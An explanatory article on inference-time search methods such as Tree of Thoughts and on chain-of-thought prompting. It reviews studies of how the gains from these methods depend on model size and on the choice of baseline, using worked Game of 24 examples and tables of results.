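# Inference-time search and model size in language models

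## Model size, prompting and search

Inference-time search is a family of methods for improving a language model's answers after training. A program uses the model to generate several possible lines of reasoning, scores them, drops the weak ones and continues the rest. The older way to improve accuracy is to use a larger model. Both require computation, so anyone who builds or buys such a system has to decide how much of each to use. That decision depends on how the two interact. Search might help small models most, help large models most, or stop helping beyond some size.

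### Parameters, tokens and temperature

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function predicts text well. A model's size is its number of parameters, usually abbreviated as in 8B for eight billion. Size is an imperfect measure of ability because training data and training method also matter. Companies do not always publish the sizes of their models, and OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, which was used for the best-known result on tree search.

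A language model takes in and produces text as tokens. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes these as words, word fragments, punctuation marks or special symbols. The model uses the prompt and everything generated so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A decoding program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. This loop never erases a token, so a mistake in the first line of a solution stays there, and later lines build on it unless the model happens to generate a correction.

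Search needs the same model to give different answers to the same prompt, and random sampling supplies that variety. The program picks each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called the temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the model's raw score for token i is z_i, the probability of that token is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. With only two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 81% of the time at T = 0.7. As T approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, so repeated attempts at zero temperature are in principle identical.

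### From one answer to many

Asking a model for a direct answer, with no written reasoning, uses the least compute. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes out a single line of reasoning step by step, so each step is already in the text when it produces the next. Sharon objects that the model commits to every step as it comes, and an early error usually carries through to the end.

One remedy, called self-consistency, is to sample several chains of reasoning and return the most common final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that majority voting raised the accuracy of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in mathematics from 79.8% to 86.7%. Voting doesn't require a judge, but it works only when good answers can match, as they can for an equation but not for an essay.

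Best-of-N sampling replaces the vote with an evaluator. The program samples N complete answers and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. The evaluator can be an exact checker (such as a set of tests for code), a reward model trained to grade solutions, or a language model prompted to grade them. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of all such parallel methods to two factors. One is coverage, the likelihood that at least one attempt is correct. When a model makes k attempts at each problem in a test, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt is also called pass@k. The other factor is how well the method picks out the correct attempt, since high coverage helps little if the evaluator keeps choosing wrong answers.

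Tree search applies the evaluator earlier, to unfinished solutions. The program can then discard a bad first step before generating the rest of the solution, and use the saved computation to try several continuations of a good first step. However, the evaluator's task is harder because it has to judge whether a partial solution is likely to succeed.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are a more recent alternative that needs no outside program. They have learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains that include checking and backtracking. Outside methods can still help because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the chains sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of argument. The 86.7% result came from a vote among these long chains.

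### Tree of Thoughts, step by step

*Tree of Thoughts* (ToT), published by Yao, Yu and colleagues in 2023, introduced the form of language-model tree search that much later work builds on. An ordinary program stores the tree and contains the controller, the rule that decides which branch to extend next. The model has no memory of the tree, so each call includes the problem and the steps so far. The model returns either possible next steps or a judgement of the steps it received. The same model therefore acts as both generator and evaluator, with a different prompt for each role.

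A person first decides how to split the problem into "thoughts". Each thought should be small enough for the model to produce several promising and different options, but big enough to evaluate meaningfully. Yao and colleagues used a word or two for crosswords, one equation for arithmetic puzzles and a paragraph-long plan for creative writing.

The generator then proposes candidates. For long thoughts, it can write k continuations in separate calls, since two independently written plans will rarely be identical. For short thoughts, Yao and colleagues asked for a list in a single call, so that the model could condition on its earlier proposals and avoid repeating them. Sharon is less confident in lists, because models trained to please users tend to produce only a few likely ideas, and a list is often less varied than independent samples would be.

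Scoring also comes in two forms. With a value prompt, the evaluator looks at one partial solution at a time and returns a number or a label. *Fleet of Agents* (2024), a later search method that reuses the arithmetic prompts, gives the labels as "sure", "likely" and "impossible". The prompt shows the model how to choose a label through quick trials. For example, if 10 and 14 are left and the target is 24, the model tries 10 + 14, gets 24 and answers "sure". With a vote prompt, the evaluator compares all the candidates several times, picking the most promising each time, and the program counts the votes. Voting suits tasks such as writing prose, where an absolute score is hard to give. But it ranks only the candidates being compared, so the program cannot use it to rank steps from different parts of the tree.

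Yao and colleagues tried two controllers. One, breadth-first search, starts from a set S₀ that holds only the problem. At step t, the program extends every state in S_{t−1}, has the evaluator score all the results, and keeps the b best as S_t. After a fixed number of steps T, it returns an answer built on the best remaining state. Sharon notes that computer scientists call this beam search. The number of states it keeps grows only in proportion to the depth, but it can't return to a discarded branch, even if the evaluator scored that branch wrongly.

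Depth-first search follows the most promising candidate until it reaches a complete solution or the evaluator's score falls to a set threshold. The program then goes back to the previous step and tries the next candidate. Yao and colleagues used this method for 5×5 crosswords, which take between five and ten steps. When they turned off backtracking, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%.

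### A worked puzzle

The standard demonstration is the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each number exactly once and combining them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts 4! × 4³ = 1,536 ways to order four numbers and place operators between them, ignoring brackets. A conventional program can try all of these almost instantly, so solving the puzzle doesn't require a language model. The puzzle is useful to researchers because answers are easy to check and a careless first move often makes 24 impossible to reach.

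Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought is one equation that replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts finish the puzzle.

1. The generator's proposals include 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. For the latter, quick trials give 10 + 13 + 13 = 36 and (13 − 10) × 13 = 39. The evaluator labels it impossible, and the program drops the branch with everything that might have grown from it. The label is right: no combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24.
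2. From 4, 4 and 10 the generator can propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. No single operation on 8 and 10 gives 24, so this branch goes too.
3. From 4 and 6 the step 4 × 6 = 24 completes the solution, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

A single chain of thought that started with 4 + 9 would have lost the game at the first of its three equations. The search in this example also wastes some work. The steps 10 − 4 = 6 and 13 − 9 = 4 leave the same pair, 4 and 6, in either order, but a program that stores sequences of steps treats the two orders as different states. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates reliably as an open problem.

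### The 2023 result

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles 901 to 1,000, a relatively hard range, from a collection of 1,362 sorted by how long people take to solve them. They ran the model in May 2023 at a temperature of 0.7. The evaluator scored each candidate three times, and the breadth-first search kept up to five states per level.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
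| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to 10 revisions, told whether each was correct | 27% |
| At least one of 100 direct answers correct | 33% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| ToT keeping one state (b = 1) | 45% |
| ToT keeping five states (b = 5) | 74% |

In the well-known comparison, ToT solves 74% of puzzles, compared with 4% for a single chain, but it uses far more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that ToT visits about 70 nodes per puzzle and makes four model calls at each, or about 280 calls. A hundred chains are a fairer baseline. At least one of them is correct on 49% of puzzles, and a real system could attain that coverage here because a few lines of code can check every expression. ToT still has a large advantage over this baseline, at 25 points.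 Voting over the same kind of sample scored only 9%, partly because voting works only when there are few possible answers, and one correct expression can take many forms.

If each chain had an independent 4% chance of solving every puzzle, a hundred chains would solve 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%, of the puzzles, rather than 49%. GPT-4 evidently had a fair chance on some puzzles and almost none on others, so repetition helped little with the hard ones.

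Most of the improvement over a single chain came from comparing several equations at each level before choosing one. With b = 1, the program keeps only one state at each level, as a chain does, but this comparison raised accuracy from 4% to 45%. Keeping five states added another 29 points. This fits the finding that about 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation.

The figure is approximate. Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, the official code release, reports a rerun that scored 69% and attributes the difference to randomness in sampling. With only 100 puzzles, the standard error is about four points, so a gap of that size between two methods would mean little.

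*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% on the Game of 24, above the 2023 results, with fewer tokens than ToT. Early reasoning models did less well when they worked without an outside search program. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of puzzles and 27% of a harder one. It calculated correctly but often wrongly concluded that no solution existed. Those puzzles were a different selection, and o1 is now several generations old.

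### Three questions about size

All of this concerns one model at a time. The role of size raises three questions that discussions of search often run together.

Researchers test whether search helps a model by comparing the same model's accuracy with and without it. The result depends on which baseline they choose, as the 4% and 49% baselines show, and on the task. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds tree search most effective where a program can reliably verify the final answer, as in mathematics and programming.

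Testing whether the gain from search grows with model size requires making the same comparison at several sizes, preferably within one family of models with similar training. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* is a study of this kind. Such a study would show a ceiling, an accuracy at which further search stops helping, if small models reached it sooner than large ones.

An equal-compute comparison tests whether a small model with search outperforms a larger model when both use the same number of arithmetic operations. The larger model needs more operations per token, so the small model can generate more tokens.

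Whether search helps a model, whether the gain depends on model size, and whether a small model with search can beat a large one without it are separate questions. Suppose search raises a small model's accuracy from 10% to 25% and a large model's from 60% to 80%. Both improve, but the large model gains more, and the small model with search is still far below the large one without it. Now suppose the small model goes from 50% to 65% and the large one from 60% to 62%. Here the gain shrinks with size, and the small model with search overtakes the large one, though whether it is the better choice still depends on how much compute the search uses.

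### Points and ratios

Whether the gain grows depends on the unit used to measure it. Here are the figures from the first invented case again.

| | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 25% | 15 | 2.5 times |
| Large model | 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.33 times |

The large model gains more in percentage points, but the small model gains far more as a ratio. Over a thousand problems, the large model solves 200 more than before and the small one 150 more, which is the count that matters to someone who wants problems solved. Ratios become erratic near zero, where a rise from 1% to 4% on a hundred puzzles is a fourfold improvement but only three more puzzles solved. Point gains are limited near the top, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points.

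Published figures do not always make clear whether a gain is in percentage points or relative to the starting accuracy. Wei and colleagues write that researchers routinely report gains of "10–40%" over ordinary decoding from tree search in mathematics and programming. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, a gain of 40% could mean a final accuracy of 90% in the first case or 70% in the second.

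## Step-by-step prompting and model size

Chain-of-thought prompting is the simplest way to make a model spend more computation on an answer, and researchers have compared its effect across model sizes since 2022. Early papers reported that it helped only very large models, but by 2025 it seemed to help older and smaller models most. Changes in the models themselves explain part of this reversal. The baseline explains much of the rest, because many models write out their reasoning even when asked only for the answer.

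### The threshold at 100 billion parameters

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote worked solutions to eight example problems and put them in the prompt before each test question. The baseline prompt gave only the final answers to the examples. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table shows some of the results for Google's LaMDA and PaLM models and OpenAI's GPT-3.

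| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with worked solutions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | 31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | 20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only at around 100B parameters and hurts most models below 10B. PaLM 62B, a clear exception, gained 20 points. On MultiArith, another set of multi-step word problems, even PaLM 8B gained 11.6 points. PaLM 62B gained 66.4 points there, more than the 52.5 gained by PaLM 540B, which already solved 42% of the problems without written steps and so had less room to improve.

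The small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning. Some repeated themselves or never reached an answer that a program could extract. To see how size helped, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 of them, left out one step in 18, and made other errors in seven. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each kind of error. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The 62B model multiplied 4 by 6, while the 540B model first converted the length to 48 inches and got the right answer, 8. Wei and colleagues caution that larger models often also receive more training, so size may not be the only cause.

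In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the worked examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then sent the question and reasoning back with a cue for the final answer. On GSM8K, PaLM gained 0.3 points at 8B, 3.5 at 62B and 30.5 at 540B. The gains again grew with model size, but the 62B model benefited far less from this instruction than from worked examples, so the size threshold depends on the prompt. It also depends on training. On MultiArith, the original 175B GPT-3 gained 15.7 points, while a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, presumably of the same size, gained 61.0.

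Other groups found the same pattern. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, cite a study by Suzgun and colleagues, who found that the gain from chain of thought grew with scale and was zero or negative for smaller versions of GPT-3. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) compared Llama-2-chat models of 7B, 13B and 70B on 29 datasets. Each step up in size added about 6% to the average score with chain of thought, but only about 2% without it.

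Researchers came to call this emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls a prompting technique emergent if it fails to help, or does harm, until a model is large enough. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that using large models for general reasoning might work better than training small ones for particular tasks.

### Small models that did well without the prompt

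Later work weakened this view in several ways. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic problems, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a large gain in mathematics for a model of any size.

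Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, tested 72 small or compressed models. On GSM8K, asking the question directly worked about as well as chain-of-thought prompts, or better. The scores were also far above those of 2022, when PaLM 540B reached 56.9% with worked examples. Accuracy in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family rose with size, from 46.8% at 0.5B to 70.0% at 1.5B, 84.7% at 3B and 91.8% at 7B. But Mistral's 7B model scored only 54.8%, about 37 points below the Qwen model of nearly the same size. Srivastava and colleagues credit Qwen's training data and methods. They suggest that recent training has already built step-by-step reasoning into the models, so a prompt asking for it adds little.

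*Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, makes the claim that most directly contradicts the 2022 papers. As Ariel and colleagues summarize it, chain of thought helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and makes a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models. The report compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts that requested only the answer and with prompts that let the model reply freely. A model that already works through the problem when replying freely gains little from being told to.

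### Reasoning that the prompt did not ask for

Models often write out their reasoning even when told not to. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the reasoning mode of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284B model, and still found at least one visible step of inference in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across the five models they tested with reasoning fully disabled, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to about 40%. Average accuracy fell by about 15 points, which suggests that the written reasoning had helped the models answer correctly.

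Ariel and colleagues measured how far this affects comparisons between models. Their panel had 29 open-weight models of up to 35B from five families. Each model answered questions from GSM8K, from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and, with one model excluded, from BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). It did so in three ways:

- With chain of thought, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step.
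- In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
- In the forced baseline, a program wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply, let the model add at most 16 tokens and then stopped it.

Because small changes in a prompt can alter accuracy, the researchers drew 24 prompt templates at random and averaged each model's results over them.

When asked for only the answer, the models wrote more than 16 tokens in 43% of replies on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. On a question about dividing 10 by 2/3, one Qwen model wrote 84 tokens explaining that it should multiply by the reciprocal. A language model judged 2,525 of the replies and found a step towards the answer in 44% to 68% of the long ones, depending on the benchmark, and in at most 1% of the short ones. Most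 of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how many replies were long. Every GSM8K reply was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". But accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings. These figures also cast doubt on the small-model results from 2025. The median model in the panel scored about 26% on GSM8K when it had no room to write out its working, so a 7B model that scores about 90% with a supposedly direct prompt is probably writing out its working.

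The choice of baseline also changed which models seemed to benefit most from chain of thought. Across the 406 possible pairs of the 29 models, switching from the requested to the forced baseline changed which model gained more in 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching between two random templates under the same baseline did so in only 4% to 8% of pairs.

This explanation fits the newer studies better than the older ones. Wei and colleagues showed their models eight examples with answers but no working. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples in the prompt, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The 2022 baseline was therefore probably close to a true direct answer, and the small models of that time did reason badly. Newer small models seldom do worse with chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues compared eight series of models,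 each containing several sizes from one family and generation. The smallest model lost accuracy in zero to three series, depending on the benchmark and baseline.

Chain-of-thought prompting can fail to improve accuracy even when models aren't already reasoning without being asked. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found no significant benefit from chain of thought when it pooled results from all its models. The largest difference was 2.78 points, on a set of numerical problems. Accuracy hardly changed even where the baseline replies were brief and the chain-of-thought replies were long.

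### Correcting the gain

Ariel and colleagues also give a way to estimate how much of a gain the requested baseline conceals. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline and R its accuracy in the requested baseline. Let w be the share of requested replies longer than 16 tokens. Suppose that long replies are as accurate as chains of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

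R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

In words, the requested baseline shows only the fraction 1 − w of the gain that the forced baseline shows.

Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max was the most accurate model on both mathematics tests, even with its reasoning mode off. On 398 questions from MATH-500, it gave long replies 79% of the time when asked for the answer alone. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. The formula predicts a gain over the requested baseline of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, and the measured gain was 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. This smaller gain understates how much written reasoning helps the model, because the model was already reasoning in most of its requested-baseline replies.

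The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. Across the panel on MATH-500, long requested replies were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chains of thought on the same questions and 17.7% for forced answers. Even so, the correction cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It failed on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Answers there are often long names, so a long reply is not a reliable sign of reasoning, and chain of thought also added little.

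### Does the gain still grow with size?

With two baselines, Ariel and colleagues could recheck the 2022 claim. This table shows how many of the eight series had gains from chain of thought that rose with the number of parameters.

| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The results don't support a general rule. On MATH-500, the claim appears strong under one baseline but no better than chance under the other. On BIG-Bench Hard, results under the forced baseline support it in every series.

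Results probably differ between benchmarks partly because some benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Three Mistral models from a single release, tested separately from the panel, show this on GSM8K. They almost never wrote long replies on that benchmark, so the two baselines are nearly the same.

| Model | Forced answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.3% | 94.4% | 70.1 |
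| Ministral 3 14B | 29.4% | 95.1% | 65.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 56.2% | 96.8% | 40.6 |

With chain of thought, all three models solve nearly all the questions. The larger model gains less because it can already answer more of them directly, as PaLM 540B could on MultiArith. In 2022, GSM8K was hard enough that small models failed with or without written steps, so larger models gained more. The Mistral models differ in more than size, though, because the largest also has a different architecture and uses only 41B of its parameters for each token.

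Size is also only a rough measure of ability, so the researchers looked at how the gain changed with a model's accuracy. They measured accuracy and gain with different templates, because otherwise a lucky baseline score would raise a model's apparent ability and lower its apparent gain, creating a false relationship. On MATH-500, the gain over the requested baseline rose by 0.033 points for each additional point of accuracy in that baseline. The corresponding slope for the forced baseline was 1.066. For a model 20 points more accurate than another, the first slope predicts an extra gain of 0.7 points and the second predicts 21.

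Part of that contrast comes from using a different measure of accuracy for each slope. When Ariel and colleagues related both gains to accuracy in the requested baseline, the slopes were 0.033 and 0.585. They also used an outside measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Gains on MATH-500 rose with the index under both baselines, by 0.884 and 1.160 points per index point, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error. The requested baseline seems to hide some of the advantage of more capable models, but how much depends on the measure of capability.

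### What the model did without the method

To judge whether a method helps large models more, a reader needs to know how well each model did without it. Kojima and colleagues tested the same GPT-3 model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. They tried two cues for the final answer, each a few words at the end of the prompt. Without chain of thought, accuracy was 12.7% with one cue and 54.3% with the other. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 42.1 points with the first cue and lowered it by 2.0 points with the second.

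The same caution applies to search, as the two baselines for Tree of Thoughts in the Game of 24 showed. Claims that voting over many chains helps larger models more are based on gains over a single written chain, which can't be compared with gains over a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues also point out that chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, and that a fair comparison would give both the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several direct prompts.

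The gain from step-by-step prompting can be measured against a model's score when it is asked for the final answer or when a program begins its reply to force one, and neither baseline suits every purpose. Forcing the answer can change a model's score for reasons other than removing its working. On MATH-500, one 35B Qwen model wrote almost no working when asked for the final answer, yet it scored 36.2% that way and 50.7% when a program began its reply. A team that will ask its deployed models for the final answer should use the score from asking as its baseline.

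Measuring gains against a baseline that doesn't match how the models will be used can lead a team to choose the wrong models for chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use chain of thought for only a third of its models and asks the rest for the final answer. If the team picked the third with the largest gains over the forced baseline, it lost 13.1 more points per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it had picked them by the requested baseline. They recommend reporting how the direct answer was obtained and how often it was long. The problem is likely to grow because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

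### Why written steps matter at any size

The experiments don't show whether a large enough model could do without written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks it could not. The argument starts from the fact that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, L, and produces each token in one pass through them. Each pass allows at most L processing steps in sequence. A longer problem adds computation within those steps but doesn't add more steps. Each time the model writes a token and reads it back, it begins another pass, so a chain of T tokens allows T passes, each building on the ones before.

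He and colleagues treat a single pass as a shallow circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth stays the same as the input grows. For a task with inputs x of length n and correct answers y(x), they ask how accurate any such circuit C could be:

shallow(n) = the maximum over C of Pr[C(x) = y(x)].

The maximum is taken over circuits up to some constant depth, with the number of gates limited by a fixed power of n. He and colleagues call this maximum the ceiling of the task. "Shallow limit" is a less confusing name, because the maximum is a property of the problem and differs from the accuracy at which more search stops helping a particular model.

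Suppose a program lets a model write its chain of thought, then replaces it with text unrelated to its content, such as a row of filler tokens. Producing the filler takes only shallow computation, and so does the single pass that reads it and gives the answer. Together they form a shallow circuit, so the model's accuracy cannot exceed the limit for shallow circuits. The proof holds for every transformer, regardless of its size or training. A bigger model may correspond to a deeper circuit, but its depth stays constant as the problem gets longer.

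The result matters most for serial tasks, where the shallow limit is below 100%. One example is multiplying a long sequence of elements from A₅, a mathematical group with 60 elements. The order matters, and the solver can keep track by writing down the running product after each element. Citing a 2013 result by Miles and Viola, He and colleagues put the shallow limit for this task at the level of guessing, or 1 in 60. They trained small transformers to write the running product, and these solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers trained without a chain managed short sequences but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which they failed.

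A larger model can therefore do without written steps on problems of limited length, which fits the rise in forced accuracy across the Mistral models. It still needs them on a serial task whose length keeps growing.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models between 1.5B and 32B on MATH-500 and on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain did no harm, but shuffling its individual tokens was as damaging as erasing it. Nobody knows the shallow limit for these two tests, so the theorem can't be used to work out how much of the loss was unavoidable. Some of the loss may have arisen because the models had learned to answer after a long chain, and a prompt without one was unfamiliar.

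An earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues avoids that objection because it changed the examples in the prompt and left the model's replies intact. LaMDA 137B solved 14.3% of GSM8K problems when the examples included worked reasoning and 6.5% when they gave only answers. It solved 6.4% when rows of dots replaced the reasoning in the examples, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer.

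## Branching written out inside one answer

A simple way to add branches to a chain of thought is to ask the model to write several lines of reasoning, compare them and choose one, in a single reply. No outside program stores the tree, scores the steps or decides which branch to extend. Researchers often call this Tree of Thoughts too, so some published claims about tree search and model size come from experiments that ran no tree search.

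*StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and concluded that branching helps only large ones. Other work on structured prompts found the biggest gains in small models. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how much of the task each prompt leaves to the model.

### Three experts in one reply

Guo and colleagues use the label Tree-of-Thought for a prompt that has the model imagine three experts solving the problem together. The experts each add reasoning step by step, discuss it and check each other's work, and the reply ends with the answer they agree on. With a second prompt, labelled Algorithm-of-Thought, the model first reasons from start to finish, then works backwards from its answer to check it.

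Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues describe the first style as exploring branches and voting, and the second as trying paths and backtracking from dead ends. Neither prompt includes those instructions. In the first, the experts could all follow the same approach, and the two-phase prompt specifies a single chain with a check at the end.

Even if a reply did branch, it would differ from a search run by a program, which can keep a bad step out of the model's later prompts. In a single reply, the second expert's reasoning follows the first's, so the branches are not independent and an early mistake can spread to all three. One expert may criticise a step, but nothing forces the model to abandon it. The experts also share one token limit, so adding branches leaves less room for each.

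On a Game of 24 puzzle with the numbers 2, 3, 13 and 13, the three experts tried whole expressions, such as (13 + 13) × 2 − 3 = 49 and (13 + 13) − (2 × 3) = 20, and agreed that the puzzle had no solution. They never compared first moves or worked out which remaining numbers could still make 24. The two-phase prompt produced a solution, 13 × 3 − 13 − 2 = 24, but in the forward phase, before any checking.

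### The comparison across 15 models

Guo and colleagues tested open-weight models from 270M to 120B parameters, which they grouped as small (six models under 5B), medium (four between 5B and 15B) and large (five above 15B). They tried chain of thought, the two branching styles and two concise styles, Chain-of-Draft (brief notes) and Sketch-of-Thought (symbols). The five tasks were GSM8K, AIME, the Game of 24, logic questions from LogiQA and everyday-knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA.

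Each model gave one reply per question at temperature zero, with a limit of 2,048 tokens on AIME and the Game of 24 and 512 on the other tasks. All five styles involve written reasoning, so the study measures branching's gain over other written styles and doesn't need to define a direct answer.

The branching styles helped only the large models, and only on the two open-ended tasks, AIME and the Game of 24. On more structured tasks, the concise styles performed about as well with far less text. For example, on a question about what reading a newspaper helps a person practise, all five styles gave the right answer, "literacy". The chain of thought took 1,192 characters, the three experts 1,912 and the symbolic sketch 69.

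Small models often guessed too early. In one problem, someone adds up the page numbers of a book, counts one page twice and gets 1,986. A 3B Qwen model assumed the book had 60 pages, which add up to 1,830, and concluded that the extra page was number 156. Its verification step then accepted 156 as a page number, despite the assumption that the book had only 60 pages. The book actually has 62 pages, and the page counted twice is 33.

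Small models also did not follow the requested format or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. A format failure can hide a correct solution. Given 3, 3, 12 and 12, Llama 3 8B wrote 12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 3 = 12 and 12 + 12 = 24. These steps are a valid solution, but the model gave its final answer as "12 + 12", which leaves out both threes. The reference solution printed beside it, (12 ÷ 3) × (3 + 3), is invalid because it uses three threes and only one 12.

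These weaknesses also appear without branching. In one of the printed failures, the model guessed early and used the wrong format in response to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. A longer, more elaborate prompt probably gives a weak model more instructions to get wrong.

Guo and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen model to choose a style for each question. They labelled 3,000 training problems with the style that gave the shortest correct reply. The three-expert style was the label for only 4.5% of them, but it worked more often than that, since a long discussion is seldom the shortest correct reply. After supervised training on these labels, the model chose Chain-of-Draft for 81% of 300 questions and did no better than with a single fixed style. It chose better after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised length.

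### How far the finding holds

The three size groups mix model families and training methods, so differences between them may not come from size. Two 7B models can differ by 37 points on GSM8K, as the previous section showed, and averaging four to six models does little to even out such gaps.

The prompts also differ in more than branching. The Sketch-of-Thought prompt contains three worked examples and the Chain-of-Draft prompt more than 20, while the chain-of-thought, three-expert and two-phase prompts contain none. A small model might handle branching better if the prompt included an example. The three-expert prompt also refers to a "math problem", although the question is where a lizard lives.

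The token limits put branching at a disadvantage at every model size, because a reply that explores several options needs more tokens. At least one reply to the puzzle with 2, 3, 13 and 13 hit the limit after some 40 attempts. On another puzzle, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, gave no final answer under either branching prompt. A higher limit might have let some unfinished searches reach an answer, so the study's results may understate how much branching helps models that reason at length.

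Guo and colleagues also made a scoring mistake on the other puzzle, which uses the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10. In an appendix, they count "no solution" as a correct reply, but (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24 is a solution. The table compares their count with the number of valid solutions across the five styles.

| Model | Counted as correct | Valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
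| Qwen 32B | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen 72B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The mistake makes the smallest model look best. Once it is corrected, only the two largest models solve the puzzle, but branching doesn't explain their success. No model solved the puzzle with the three-expert prompt, and Qwen 72B solved it with plain chain of thought as well as with the two-phase prompt. Qwen 32B looped under four of the five styles, so looping wasn't confined to small models.

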